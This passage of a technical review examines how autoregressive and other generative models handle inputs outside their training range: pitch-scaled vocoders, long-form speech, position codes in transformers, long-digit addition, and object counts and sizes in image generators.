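where *F*ₛ is the number of samples per second and *a* is the number of points to use from each cycle, which they set to 8. At 22,050 samples a second, *E* is 27.6 for 100 Hz and 13.8 for 200 Hz, which round up to 28 and 14. Four such adaptive layers, with *d* equal to 1, 2, 4 and 8, then have these spacings:

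| F0 | Samples per cycle | Spacing of the four layers, in samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 220.5 | 28, 56, 112, 224 |
| 200 Hz | 110.25 | 14, 28, 56, 112 |

In both rows, the layers look back by about an eighth, a quarter, a half and the whole of a cycle.

The formula for a pure tone explains why this should help. The multiplier *c* = 2 cos *w* depends on pitch when the samples are neighbours, but when they are an eighth of a cycle apart, *w* is always 45 degrees and *c* is always 1.41. A 600 Hz tone therefore gives the adaptive layers the same pattern as a 300 Hz tone, so they don't need to extrapolate. The researchers built in a part of the law that they already knew, as Aguilar and colleagues did with their sine and cosine inputs.

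Speech also contains hisses and clicks that do not repeat with the pitch cycle, so Quasi-Periodic WaveNet combines twelve ordinary layers with four adaptive ones. Wu and colleagues compared it on the pure tones with the full-size WaveNet, a compact WaveNet with a receptive field of 61 samples, and a network with only adaptive layers. The table gives each network's pitch error.

| Requested tone | Full-size WaveNet | Compact WaveNet | Quasi-Periodic WaveNet | Adaptive layers only |
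|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 Hz | 1.75 | 2.93 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 50–80 Hz | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 100–400 Hz | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 450–600 Hz | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 650–800 Hz | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

The purely adaptive network got the pitch nearly right everywhere, although above 650 Hz its tones had less than twice the power of the noise around them. The mixed network did well just outside the training range, but at 10–40 Hz it failed as badly as the plain WaveNet. Putting the adaptive layers before the ordinary ones reduced the error at 10–40 Hz to 0.18, so the benefit of a built-in relation depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

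The compact WaveNet had no adaptive layers, but its pitch was much more accurate than the full-size network's above the training range. The full-size network's longer receptive field may have let it learn whole familiar waves instead of a rule about the last few samples.

### Speech with its pitch scaled

Wu, Hayashi and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-Periodic WaveNet Vocoder*, had already tried the repair on speech. They trained the networks on about three hours of recordings from many speakers, then tested them on new sentences from two women and two men among those speakers. They multiplied each sentence's F0 by a constant, left the other features unchanged and compared the pitch of the output with the requested F0.

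| F0 multiplied by | Full-size WaveNet | Compact WaveNet | Quasi-Periodic WaveNet | WORLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 3/4 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 3/2 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The full-size WaveNet's error roughly doubled at both half and double pitch. It still followed most of the change, since the error would have been about 0.69 if its output had stayed at the original pitch. The repair removed over a third of the increase in error at half pitch and over half of it at double pitch, with a network about half the size. Every figure probably includes some measurement error, because pitch-detection programs make mistakes.

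The adaptive layers stopped helping when ordinary layers greatly outnumbered them. In a network with thirty ordinary layers and the same four adaptive ones, Wu and colleagues measured errors of 0.33 at half pitch and 0.26 at double pitch, no better than the plain WaveNet's.

Ten people who worked on speech or audio also compared the outputs. WORLD's output was the reference, because nobody has a recording of a person saying the same sentence in the same way at half the pitch. At changed pitches, the listeners generally judged the repaired network's pitch to be closer to the reference than WaveNet's. For women's voices, they found its speech more natural than WaveNet's at half the pitch but less natural at one and a half times the pitch. A likely reason for the latter is that shorter cycles shorten the receptive field, from 886 samples at 50 Hz to 136 at 500 Hz.

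### Familiar pitch, familiar spectrum, new combination

If we double the F0 of a man's voice, most of the new values occur in women's voices in the training data, but never with this man's spectrum, so the input is a new combination of pitch and spectrum. If we halve it, many values are lower than any in the training data, and the model has to extend the relation it learned to cover them.

Wu and colleagues write that new combinations also markedly degrade a WaveNet vocoder, citing earlier work on voice conversion, which makes a recording of one person sound like another. Their own measurements suggest that pitch accuracy suffers little, so the damage in voice conversion may lie mainly in sound quality. In *Statistical Voice Conversion with Quasi-Periodic WaveNet Vocoder*, Wu, Tobing and colleagues (2019) gave the networks converted spectra and F0 values adjusted to the target speaker. The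 full-size WaveNet's pitch error was 0.15, about the same as for unaltered speech in the scaling test.

*Quasi-Periodic Parallel WaveGAN* (Wu, Hayashi and colleagues, 2020) provides a better comparison because it reports results for men and women separately. Parallel WaveGAN is a non-autoregressive vocoder that turns random noise and acoustic features into all the samples at once. It is trained alongside a second network that learns to distinguish real from generated speech. The researchers added pitch-dependent layers to this vocoder too.

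| Voices and scaling | Most F0 values | Parallel WaveGAN | Repaired version | WORLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, unchanged | In range | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Men, doubled | In range, new combination | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Men, halved | Out of range | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Women, unchanged | In range | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Women, halved | In range, new combination | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Women, doubled | Out of range | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

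The pitch error barely changed for new combinations, but for pitches outside the training range it nearly doubled for women and almost tripled for men. WORLD's error also rose for the lowest voices, so part of the 0.43 may arise because such low pitches are hard to measure. A smaller repaired version, with 16 layers instead of 20, reduced this error to 0.21, almost the same as WORLD's.

This result makes it hard to attribute the weakness to autoregression. Parallel WaveGAN never receives its own output, so it can't drift from the right pitch through accumulated errors, yet it also fails at pitches outside its training range. Both networks have a fixed spacing between inputs, treat F0 as an ordinary number and were trained on a limited range of pitches. The same repair helped both networks, which suggests that these shared features cause the weakness. Feeding predictions back may still add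 to WaveNet's errors, but the two networks differ too much in size and training to isolate that effect.

### Newer vocoders

WaveNet was slow, and faster vocoders that generate many samples at once have replaced it for many uses. In *QHARMA-GAN*, Chen and Toda (2025) tested several of these vocoders on scaled pitches. One was a version of Vocos that takes F0 as an extra input, trained on 110 English speakers. Its pitch error was 0.67 with F0 doubled and 0.34 with F0 raised by half an octave. Output with unchanged pitch would have errors of 0.69 and 0.35.

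The main reason is probably that Vocos also receives a *mel-spectrogram*, a picture of the sound's energy at each frequency, which still shows the original pitch. F0 and the mel-spectrogram always agreed in training, so training didn't teach the network to follow F0 when they conflict. The WaveNet vocoders of 2019 and 2020 largely avoided this conflict because WORLD's spectrum is designed to contain little information about pitch. Leaving the training range can't be the main reason, since a shift of half an octave keeps many voices within the range of the 110 speakers.

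Chen and Toda's own vocoder builds voiced sound by adding sine waves at multiples of F0, and its network estimates only each wave's strength and alignment. The vocoder's error at double pitch was 0.10, but listeners rated the naturalness of the doubled voices at only 2.72 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for the unchanged ones. WORLD's ratings fell about as far, and a man's voice at twice its pitch might sound unnatural even if a program produced it perfectly.

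Singing is a fairer test because the high notes are real and their features are consistent with one another. Chen and Toda trained vocoders on Japanese speech and tested them on Chinese songs. Vocos and two other neural vocoders failed on very low and very high notes, especially those of sopranos. Chen and Toda attribute this to the lack of such frequencies in the training data. Their own vocoder produced these notes smoothly. Songs differ from speech in more than pitch, but those differences were the same for all four vocoders.

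In *PitchFlower*, Torres, Roebel and Obin (2025) used training to remove the conflict between inputs. They flattened the pitch of each input recording, shifted it at random by up to five semitones and supplied the true F0 separately. To reconstruct the original, the network had to take its pitch from the F0 input. It followed new combinations of voice and pitch well, but could still produce only F0 values that had occurred in training, roughly 60 to 700 Hz. It could lower a high voice by an octave and a half but could not lower low voices much below about 60 Hz, so the target pitch mattered more than the size of the shift. This is good evidence that a network can learn to handle new combinations of voice and pitch without learning to extend the relation beyond the pitch range it was trained on.

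### Speaking rate

Recent work on speech generators has also tested their control of speaking rate. *VoXtream2* (2026) tested rates from 1 to 7 syllables a second. The system was reliable from 1, which is far slower than ordinary speech, up to about 5 or 6. *Word-Level Emotional Expression Control in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025) changed the rate by stretching or compressing the example recording that the system imitates. This worked best between 50% and 200% of the recording's original length. Below 40%, the speech became unintelligible, and above 300% it hardly slowed any further.

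These limits could have causes other than the range of the training data. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (September 2026) identifies a direction in a network's internal values that corresponds to speed. Speech broke down at the slow extreme when the researchers added a fixed amount along this direction at each step, but all three autoregressive systems they tested remained stable when they set the position along it to a fixed value. The systems were therefore able to speak that slowly, and the first method of control had caused the breakdown. To show that a rate limit comes from the training data, one would have to compare it with the rates in that data, as Torres and colleagues did for pitch.

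### Continuing an unfamiliar voice

Autoregressive models have been much more successful with new speakers. The original WaveNet selected one of 109 voices by a code number, so it could not represent anyone else. *AudioLM* (2022) describes a model that takes the voice from a recording. It predicts *tokens*, which are codes for short stretches of sound, and can continue a three-second prompt from a speaker who was not in its training data. In a test of seven-second continuations, a classifier identified the speaker as the one in the prompt in more than 92% of cases. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes a model whose continuations also preserve rhythm, intonation, tempo and background sounds such as applause.

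An unfamiliar speaker is usually a new input in the sense used for the tones. AudioLM's training recordings and test prompts were all audiobook readings, so a new reader's pitch and timbre would normally fall within the range of the many readers in training. A model could succeed with such a voice and still fail on a soprano, whose notes are higher than any of those readers' voices.

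## Speech and text longer than any training example

A new reader's voice usually falls within the range of the training voices, but a long enough text can take a speech generator outside its training range, whatever the voice. Like pitch, length has a training range, which ends at the longest training example. Length made little difference to WaveNet, whose predictions depend only on the last fraction of a second. Most later sequence models are *transformers*, whose predictions can depend on the entire input and on each element's position in it.

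Transformers combine elements through *attention*. The network computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for every position it can use. The dot product of the query with each key is a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values using those weights. An average does not depend on the order of its terms, so designers either supply *position codes* or let the network infer the order from the restriction that each element can attend only to earlier ones.

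### Where position codes run out

An *absolute* code assigns each position a learned vector, which the network adds to the element at that position. If no training example has more than 512 elements, the model either has no vector for position 513 or has one that training never adjusted.

A *relative* code depends on the distance between two elements. Google's T5 model groups distances into buckets and adds a learned number for each bucket to the attention scores. With 16 buckets and a limit of 64, each distance up to 7 has its own number, distances from 20 to 26 share one, and all distances of 64 or more share the last. A distance of 5,000 therefore gets a number that was adjusted in training, but the code can't distinguish it from a distance of 64.

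Most open-weight language models use a *rotary* code. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position *t*, it turns arrow number *i* through the angle *tθᵢ*, with

$$\theta_i=\Theta^{-2i/d}$$

where *d* is the number of entries in the vector and Θ is a constant, often 10,000. As *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) explains, the score then depends only on the distance between the two positions, yet models handle reliably only the distances that occurred in training.

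The slow arrows cause the problem. With *d* = 128, the fastest arrow turns 57 degrees per token and completes a full turn within seven tokens, while the slowest needs about 54,000. If the training texts have 4,096 tokens, the slowest arrows of two tokens never differ by more than 27 degrees, so the cosine of that angle, which enters the score, stays between 0.89 and 1. At a distance of 16,384 tokens, the cosine is −0.32. *Beyond Real* (2025) attributes poor extrapolation to such negative values, which never occurred for these arrows in training.

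*Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brings the angles back into range by dividing the positions of distant tokens by the smallest whole number that fits the text into the training window. Nearby tokens keep their exact positions. If a model trained on windows of 32,768 tokens is given 131,072, the method divides by four, so token 100,000 counts as position 25,000. On retrieval and tracking tasks at six lengths, this raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average score from 73.1% to 86.7%. The method changes nothing inside the training window, so the whole gain must come from the two lengths beyond it, where it averages about 41 points.

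Longer inputs also dilute attention, whatever the position encoding. If one relevant token scores 10 before the softmax and all the others score 0, the relevant token receives 84% of the attention weight when there are 4,096 others, but only 14% when there are 131,072.

A transformer without position codes never meets an unfamiliar code, but it can still lose accuracy at unfamiliar distances. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained small transformers to copy ten numbers after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then changed only the delay, keeping the input at 256 tokens. Accuracy fell at delays outside the trained range, most with the rotary code and least with no code. Unfamiliar positions cannot explain the failure, because the inputs were no longer than in training, and neither can accumulated errors, because the models predicted each number from the real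 earlier ones.

### A pointer that moves through the text

A text-to-speech model relates two sequences of different lengths. In a common design, an encoder turns the text into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder generates tokens for short slices of sound while attending to both its earlier output and the text vectors. Relative position encoding works for the earlier output. But the 500th slice of sound has no obvious distance from the 60th text vector, so the decoder has to find its place in the text mainly by matching content.

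At Google DeepMind, Battenberg, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Unbounded Length Generalization in Autoregressive Transformer-Based Text-to-Speech*, trained such a model, based on T5, on utterances of at most 9.6 seconds. They then built a second version, Very Attentive Tacotron, which keeps a pointer *p* to a place in the text. At each of 40 steps a second, a small recurrent network outputs a positive number, and the pointer advances by that amount. It can never move back. The attention score between decoder step *i* and text vector *j* becomes

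$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}+\beta(p_i-j)$$

The first term compares content, as before. The second is a learned curve that depends only on the text vector's distance from the pointer. At the start of training, the curve is a bell-shaped window around the pointer. Beyond a distance of 64, the system subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, so remote text receives practically no weight. The network learns the pointer positions along with everything else, without labels for the correct positions.

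At the start of training, the pointer moves about a quarter of a text vector per step, or 96 vectors in 9.6 seconds. At that speed it would reach vector 900 after 90 seconds, far outside the training range. But the curve β takes only the difference *p* − *j* as input, and this difference is the same for the next text vector after eighty seconds of speech as after two, because that vector is always one place ahead of the pointer.

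On ordinary test sentences of up to 20 seconds, listeners found the versions with and without the pointer about equally natural. Battenberg and colleagues also ran a speech recogniser on the output and counted wrong characters. For a voice from an audiobook collection, the error rate was 10.2% without the pointer, 3.3% with it, and 2.9% for real recordings. They then tested longer text, using 1,034 passages from the first Harry Potter novel of up to 1,500 characters, or about 90 seconds of speech. The plain model's error rate rose sharply soon after passages exceeded the training length. It dropped or repeated whole clauses and sometimes babbled. The version with the pointer stayed accurate up to the longest passages, which were more than nine times the training length.

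Someone reading aloud moves steadily forward through a text, whatever its length. The next sound depends mostly on the text around the current place, and the place then moves on a little. Neither the sound nor the movement depends on how much text came before. With the pointer, a long passage is therefore a series of familiar local situations, much like the steady tone that goes on for an hour, and the model hardly has to extrapolate.

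Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019), in *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, had already argued that quantities inside a network should stay within their training range however long the sequence becomes. As with the pitch-dependent layers added to WaveNet, the researchers have to know part of the law in advance. Forward movement suits reading aloud, but it would suit translation less well where the two languages differ in word order.

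### Long texts in current speech generators

Many newer speech generators have no such pointer. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Wang, Durmuş and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-TTS, an open-weight autoregressive model, on many customer-service scripts, ten times each. The table gives the percentage of wrong words for the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

| Words in the text | Average error | Worst of ten attempts | Worst of ten after repair |
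|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 2.7% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 500–1,000 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| 1,000–1,500 | 4.2% | 11.2% | 3.3% |
| Over 1,500 | 16.6% | 35.2% | 3.4% |

A larger version did worse on the longest texts, with an average error of 29.9%. The researchers found that some of the network's attention heads had learned by themselves to follow the text. Errors began when these heads jumped ahead or stopped moving. The repair detects this, returns to the point where it began and forces the heads to advance in order for a while. It worked for both versions of Qwen3-TTS but hardly helped another model, VoxCPM2, on texts of over 1,300 words, so losing the place in the text can't explain all the errors. *MagpieTTS-LF* (Ghosh, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved long speech in a similar way, with a gentler push forward and no retraining.

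Wang and colleagues do not compare their texts with the lengths used in training, so these tests alone do not show that the training range sets the limit. *Balalaika-Longform* (2026) supplies the comparison by further training three autoregressive models on either short or long stretches of Russian speech. On texts of about 1,200 words, training on long stretches lowered the error rate by 53 percentage points for two models and by 41 for the third. After training on short stretches, Qwen3-TTS typically stopped speaking after about 60 seconds and did worse than with no further training. It had apparently learned to stop near the length of its training examples.

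In *Speaking Longer Than Learned*, Lim, Woo and Kim (2026) studied models that speak while the text is still arriving. They found that pronunciation already got worse near the end of the training range, and traced this to the positions in use rather than to the loss of earlier context.

### Adding numbers with more digits

Addition is a stricter test than speech because one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) divides addition into two tasks. The first is adding two digits and a carry, which has only 200 possible cases, so short sums can cover them all. The second is finding which two digits to add, and this becomes a different problem as the numbers get longer.

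Researchers often write the numbers backwards, units first, so that each digit of the answer depends only on one column and the carry from the previous one. In the usual order, the first digit can depend on the last: 49,999 + 50,000 is 99,999, but 49,999 + 50,001 is 100,000. Written backwards, 347 + 825 = 1172 looks like this:

| Symbol | 7 | 4 | 3 | + | 5 | 2 | 8 | = | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
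| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Matching code | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

When two three-digit numbers are written units first, their units digits are at positions 1 and 5. With 100-digit numbers, they are at positions 1 and 102, so both the positions and the distance between matching digits fall outside the training range. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), the best model with absolute position codes, trained on numbers of up to five digits, solved 3.1% of six-digit sums and none of the longer ones. Relative position codes helped considerably, and the largest models using them solved 75% of 17-digit sums.

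McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, gave digits with the same place value the same code, as in the last row of the table. Their training numbers had at most 20 digits, but the codes started from a random value between 1 and 100, so training covered codes up to about 120. In the test, the codes always started from 1. The models solved 92.9% of sums with more than 20 and up to 100 digits, and a variant that applied the same layers repeatedly solved 99.1%. The models stayed accurate up to about 120 digits, roughly where the trained codes end. Cho and Cha (2024), in *Position Coupling*, used a similar scheme to extend addition from 30 digits in training to 200 in testing, with more than 95% of answers exactly right.

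Another approach needs no special position codes. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer without them to add numbers of up to 16 digits, with their digits written in reverse order. They then had it answer 50,000 sums of 17-digit numbers, added its answers to the training data, trained it again and moved on to 18 digits. After repeated rounds, the model was nearly perfect on numbers of up to 100 digits, although the researchers had supplied correct answers only for numbers of up to 16 digits.

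With numbers in the usual order, starting from ten digits, the same procedure collapsed within ten rounds because the model was training on its own wrong answers. These tended to be too short, so the researchers discarded answers noticeably shorter than the longest in the batch, without checking whether the rest were correct. Accuracy then stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

This method has the model solve sums one digit longer than those it has trained on, then trains it on its answers. Its success at 100 digits shows that a model can extend its range by training on its own output when researchers keep posing slightly harder problems and most of the answers are right. Because the final model has trained on sums about as long as those it solves, the result doesn't show that a model trained on 16-digit sums can solve 100-digit ones directly.

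General language models have also struggled with long sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell substantially with length for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually calculated the sum with a short program. Many errors came from adding digits in the wrong columns, so these models too had trouble matching digits. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its input groups digits in threes.

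Other errors came from carries, in columns whose digits added up to 9 or 10. For several models these errors were nearly independent, so the chance of avoiding them all shrinks with each such column, as it does with each step in a long text. A 75-digit sum has about 15 of these columns. A longer sum therefore has more places where an error can occur, even if nothing in the input is unfamiliar. This may be why, in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), accuracy was between 97.7% and 99.6% for two-digit numbers and already lower at four and six digits, lengths that are very likely to appear in a language model's training data.

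### Accepting a longer input and applying a rule more times

Claims about length often conflate two abilities: producing fluent or intelligible output on a longer input, and applying the same rule more times than any training example required. Position codes that stay in range help with the first but do not guarantee the second.

Mamba is a recurrent model that carries a fixed-size summary from each element to the next and has no position codes that could run out. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), it learned five-digit addition perfectly but extended it little or not at all to longer numbers. The same happened when it only had to copy the two numbers into a command for a calculator, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle. It handled longer sums when it could work step by step with an external memory.

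Speech models can also fail on repetitive sentences at lengths they otherwise handle. In *Repetition, Not Length*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) had six models speak sentences that repeated one word up to 32 times ("The dog was very, very …"), along with sentences of the same length in which no word occurred twice in a row. From six repetitions upwards, the models got 94.3% of the varied sentences exactly right but 18.2% of the repetitive ones. Four of the models typically produced 25 repetitions when asked for 48, but 17 when asked for 128.

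Attention has little content by which to tell identical words apart, so an explicit pointer to the current place in the text should help. The evidence mostly fits this, although Borodin and colleagues consider the cause of miscounting unresolved. Battenberg and colleagues found that the plain model made mistakes in 14 of 27 phrases with repeated words, in one case turning nine repetitions into 52, while the version with the pointer made no mistakes. Borodin and colleagues' comparison models included VITS, which assigns a duration to each piece of text, and F5-TTS, which fixes only the total duration. VITS did no worse on repetitive sentences than on varied ones, but F5-TTS did much worse. Neither model is autoregressive, so feeding predictions back can't be the only cause of miscounting.

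Transformers can represent a rule that works at any length. *ALTA* (2024) describes a hand-written addition program, compiled into a transformer's weights, that made no errors on numbers of 1 to 50 digits. The program needs *N* + 2 layers for *N* digits and reuses the same layers to reach that depth, so its computation has to grow with the number of digits. An autoregressive model can do more computation by writing more tokens, and *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that a longer chain of reasoning in segments of familiar length is much easier than a longer input.

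The harder part is learning such a rule from short examples. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) points to growing evidence that a larger model or more examples often make no decisive difference. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, prove a related result for simplified transformers without position codes. For a given true rule and size of network there is a length *C* such that a network that agrees with the rule on every input up to *C* agrees with it at all lengths. If training uses *N* random strings of up to *K* symbols from an alphabet of *s* symbols, their limit on the error for longer strings is proportional to

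$$\frac{1}{N\cdot\Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)\ge C\right]}$$

The probability in the denominator is the chance of at least *C* successes in *K* trials, each with success probability 1/*s*. With two symbols and *C* = 10, it is 1/1,024 for strings of length 10 and 0.59 for strings of length 20. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 therefore improves the guarantee about as much as using 600 times more examples. There is no guarantee for strings shorter than *C*.

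Fewer, longer strings also worked better in experiments on small artificial languages, and the long Russian recordings had a similar benefit. But the theorem assumes an idealised learner, and *C* can grow exponentially with the size of parts of the network. For a full-size language model, *C* would be far longer than any practical training text.

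## Images generated one pixel or one token at a time

Unlike speech and text, an image has no natural order, so anyone generating one autoregressively has to choose an order for its pixels or tokens. That order determines which parts of the image each prediction can depend on.

### How PixelCNN orders an image

PixelCNN works through an image row by row from the top, moving left to right. At each pixel it predicts the red value first, then green given red, then blue given both. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) writes the probability of an image as the same chain-rule product that WaveNet uses for sound. For each colour value, the network outputs 256 probabilities, one for each brightness level.

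The network consists of convolutions, which normally combine a pixel with its neighbours on all sides. In training the whole real image is available, so an ordinary convolution could copy the value it should predict. PixelCNN prevents this with a *mask* that sets some of the weights to zero. The first layer keeps only four of the nine weights in a 3 × 3 filter, those for the three pixels above and the one to the left. Later layers also keep the central weight, because the features at that position no longer depend on the value being predicted.

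Masking created a *blind spot* in the original design. In a stack of 3 × 3 filters, information must move down at least one row for each column it moves left. A pixel one row up and two columns to the right therefore never affects the prediction, however many layers the network has. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes a fix that uses one stack of filters for all the rows above and another for the pixels to the left in the current row.

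### Completing a half-seen digit

When a model generates an image, its "history" is whatever it has already drawn. *Tutorial 12* in the UvA DL Notebooks, from a University of Amsterdam course, demonstrates this with a small PixelCNN trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The model receives the top ten rows of each digit and generates the remaining 18 rows twelve times.

For a 7 and a 6, all twelve completions resembled the original shape, though some of the sixes were deformed. The top of a 9 could belong to several digits, and the model completed it as 0, 3, 8 or 9, so the given part of the image limited the completion without fully determining it.

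All three digits came from the training set, so the demonstration doesn't test the model on new inputs. PixelCNN also can't use the bottom of a digit to draw the top, because none of its predictions use the pixels below. *Probabilistic Semantic Inpainting with Pixel Constrained CNNs* (2018) points out that filling arbitrary gaps requires a modified model.

### From pixels to tokens and scales

Generating an image pixel by pixel is slow because a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and each needs its own pass through the network. Most newer autoregressive generators therefore predict tokens, as the speech models do. An encoder network turns the image into a small grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list. That entry's position in the list is the token, and a decoder network turns the finished grid back into pixels. With a 16 × 16 grid,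 the same image takes 256 predictions. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders* (2019) describes an early system of this kind, which used PixelCNN to predict the tokens.

*Visual autoregressive* (VAR) models predict a very coarse version of the image first and then successively finer ones, rather than working row by row (*ExtraVAR*, 2026). Each step produces all the tokens of the next scale together, so the model predicts each detail from the whole picture at lower resolution, including the parts below it and to its right.

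### Pictures larger than the training images

PixelCNN's filters don't depend on image size, so the same network can generate larger images than it was trained on. When the Amsterdam tutorial used its digit model to generate 64 × 64 pixel images, the results were abstract figures, with an occasional digit in the upper left corner.

This failure is hard to classify because the training data do not determine the right answer. A large digit, a small digit on a black background and a page of several digits would all be reasonable. The task is better defined for photographs, because doubling the resolution stretches every edge over twice as many pixels, much as halving the pitch of a voice stretches each cycle over twice as many samples.

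Models that generate an image scale by scale have an advantage here, because they have already learned how an image changes from one scale to the next. *FlexVAR* (2025) describes one trained only on images of up to 256 pixels a side. At each step, it predicts the complete image at that scale, whereas the original VAR predicts a correction to the coarser scales. At 512 × 512, its one-billion-parameter version was competitive with a 2.3-billion-parameter VAR model trained at that size. The early steps set the composition at sizes seen in training, so only the last steps have to extend what the model learned.

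Some models of this type handle larger images less well. *Qwen-Image-HD* (2026), which covers a hybrid of autoregression and diffusion, names repetition and distorted structure as the faults that methods for generating larger images have to counter. *ExtraVAR* traces failures in VAR models to their position codes and corrects the codes differently at each stage, without retraining.

### Six dots in training, four to nine in the output

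The number of objects in a picture is easy to control, so it is useful for testing what a generator has learned. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) trained generators on images that all contained the same number of dots, with random colours and positions. Models trained only on images with six dots generated images with four to nine.

These models came from two families that produce all the pixels at once, so none was autoregressive. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains an image generator alongside a second network that learns to tell the generated images from real ones. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) compresses each image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from it. The two families behaved similarly across different architectures and settings.

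The images with nine dots are errors on the training distribution rather than a sign of extrapolation, because a correct model would have drawn six every time. They reveal an inductive bias towards treating neighbouring counts as similar. When the training images contained either two or four objects, the models were especially likely to draw three. When the images contained two or ten, the output clustered around both numbers, as if the models had learned each one separately. The bias spreads probability to nearby counts but does not enable the models to draw any number on request.

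An autoregressive model conditions on the dots it has already drawn, provided its receptive field reaches them, so it could learn never to start a seventh. But it would have to give a new dot almost zero probability at every remaining position. If 500 possible positions remain after the sixth dot and the model gives a new dot a probability of 0.1% at each, 39% of the images will contain at least one extra dot. An autoregressive model might therefore make the same mistakes as a GAN for a different reason, but the 2018 experiments can't show whether it would.

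### Number sense with new sizes and layouts

In *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (December 2025), D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues examined whether VAEs represent number. They trained the networks to reconstruct 50,000 images containing 1 to 50 squares, without telling them the counts. They then fitted a linear formula to estimate the count from each network's internal code. For the version whose code could hold the most information, the estimates were off by 1.71 squares on average.

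In the training images, the squares varied in size and were spread over the whole picture. In one new test set, all the squares in an image were the same size, and in another they were confined to a circle. The average error ranged from 1.76 to 2.65 across the sizes and from 1.78 to 2.30 across the circles. A version whose code could hold only a hundredth as much information had an error of 5.08 even on ordinary images, and failed when the squares were very small.

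The researchers kept the network fixed but refitted the linear formula for each new test set. The results therefore show that the code still contained the count, but not that a single formula could recover it in every test set. The tests varied the size and layout while keeping the count within the familiar range of 1 to 50, which makes them closest to tests of new combinations.

The same network could also generate images with a requested number of squares. It was accurate for small numbers but systematically drew too few squares for large ones, even though all the requested numbers were within the training range.

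### Current generators asked for many objects

Recent work on counting mostly concerns *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) further trained three such models, with 2.5 to 12 billion parameters, on up to 500,000 artificial images containing 1 to 50 objects. The models produced the exact number of objects less than 23% of the time, even for counts within that range, and neither a larger model nor more data reliably helped. One cause was the starting noise, which biased the models towards particular counts regardless of the prompt. A generator that predicts tokens in sequence does not start from noise, so this explanation does not apply to it.

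The paper also lists GPT-4o, whose image generator OpenAI describes as autoregressive, among the models that often draw the wrong number of objects. On earlier benchmarks, performance fell when prompts asked for more than five objects, and even leading models struggled to get half of the single-digit requests right. Pictures of six to nine objects are common, so such models have almost certainly trained on some, and these errors probably don't occur because the requested numbers are outside the training range.

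Every kind of image generator tested so far has trouble producing larger numbers of objects. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) requested images of 1 to 100 objects from five commercial systems, two open models and two methods designed for counting. Accuracy fell sharply as the number rose, and all nine performed poorly above 50.

Wadhwa and colleagues offer an explanation that does not involve training data. If objects are assigned to a limited number of places, some will land in the same place, and the number lost at first grows roughly with the square of the count. With 100 places chosen at random, the average loss is only 0.1 objects out of 5, but 1.8 out of 20 and more than 10 out of 50. Coordinating the placement reduces these losses. Drawing in sequence should make coordination easier, because each new object can depend on those already there, but GPT-4o often miscounts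 too, so drawing in sequence doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

Exact accuracy can also hide a partly learned relation. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) notes that a model that follows the number loosely scores about the same as one that ignores it. The study gave five open diffusion models the same starting noise with different number words. For requests between two and eight, the larger number produced more objects in 80 to 99% of the image pairs whose counts differed. Above ten, some models still followed the number much better than others. Without published training sets, we can't tell whether the models had seen few or no examples of these larger counts.

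### Familiar attributes in unseen combinations

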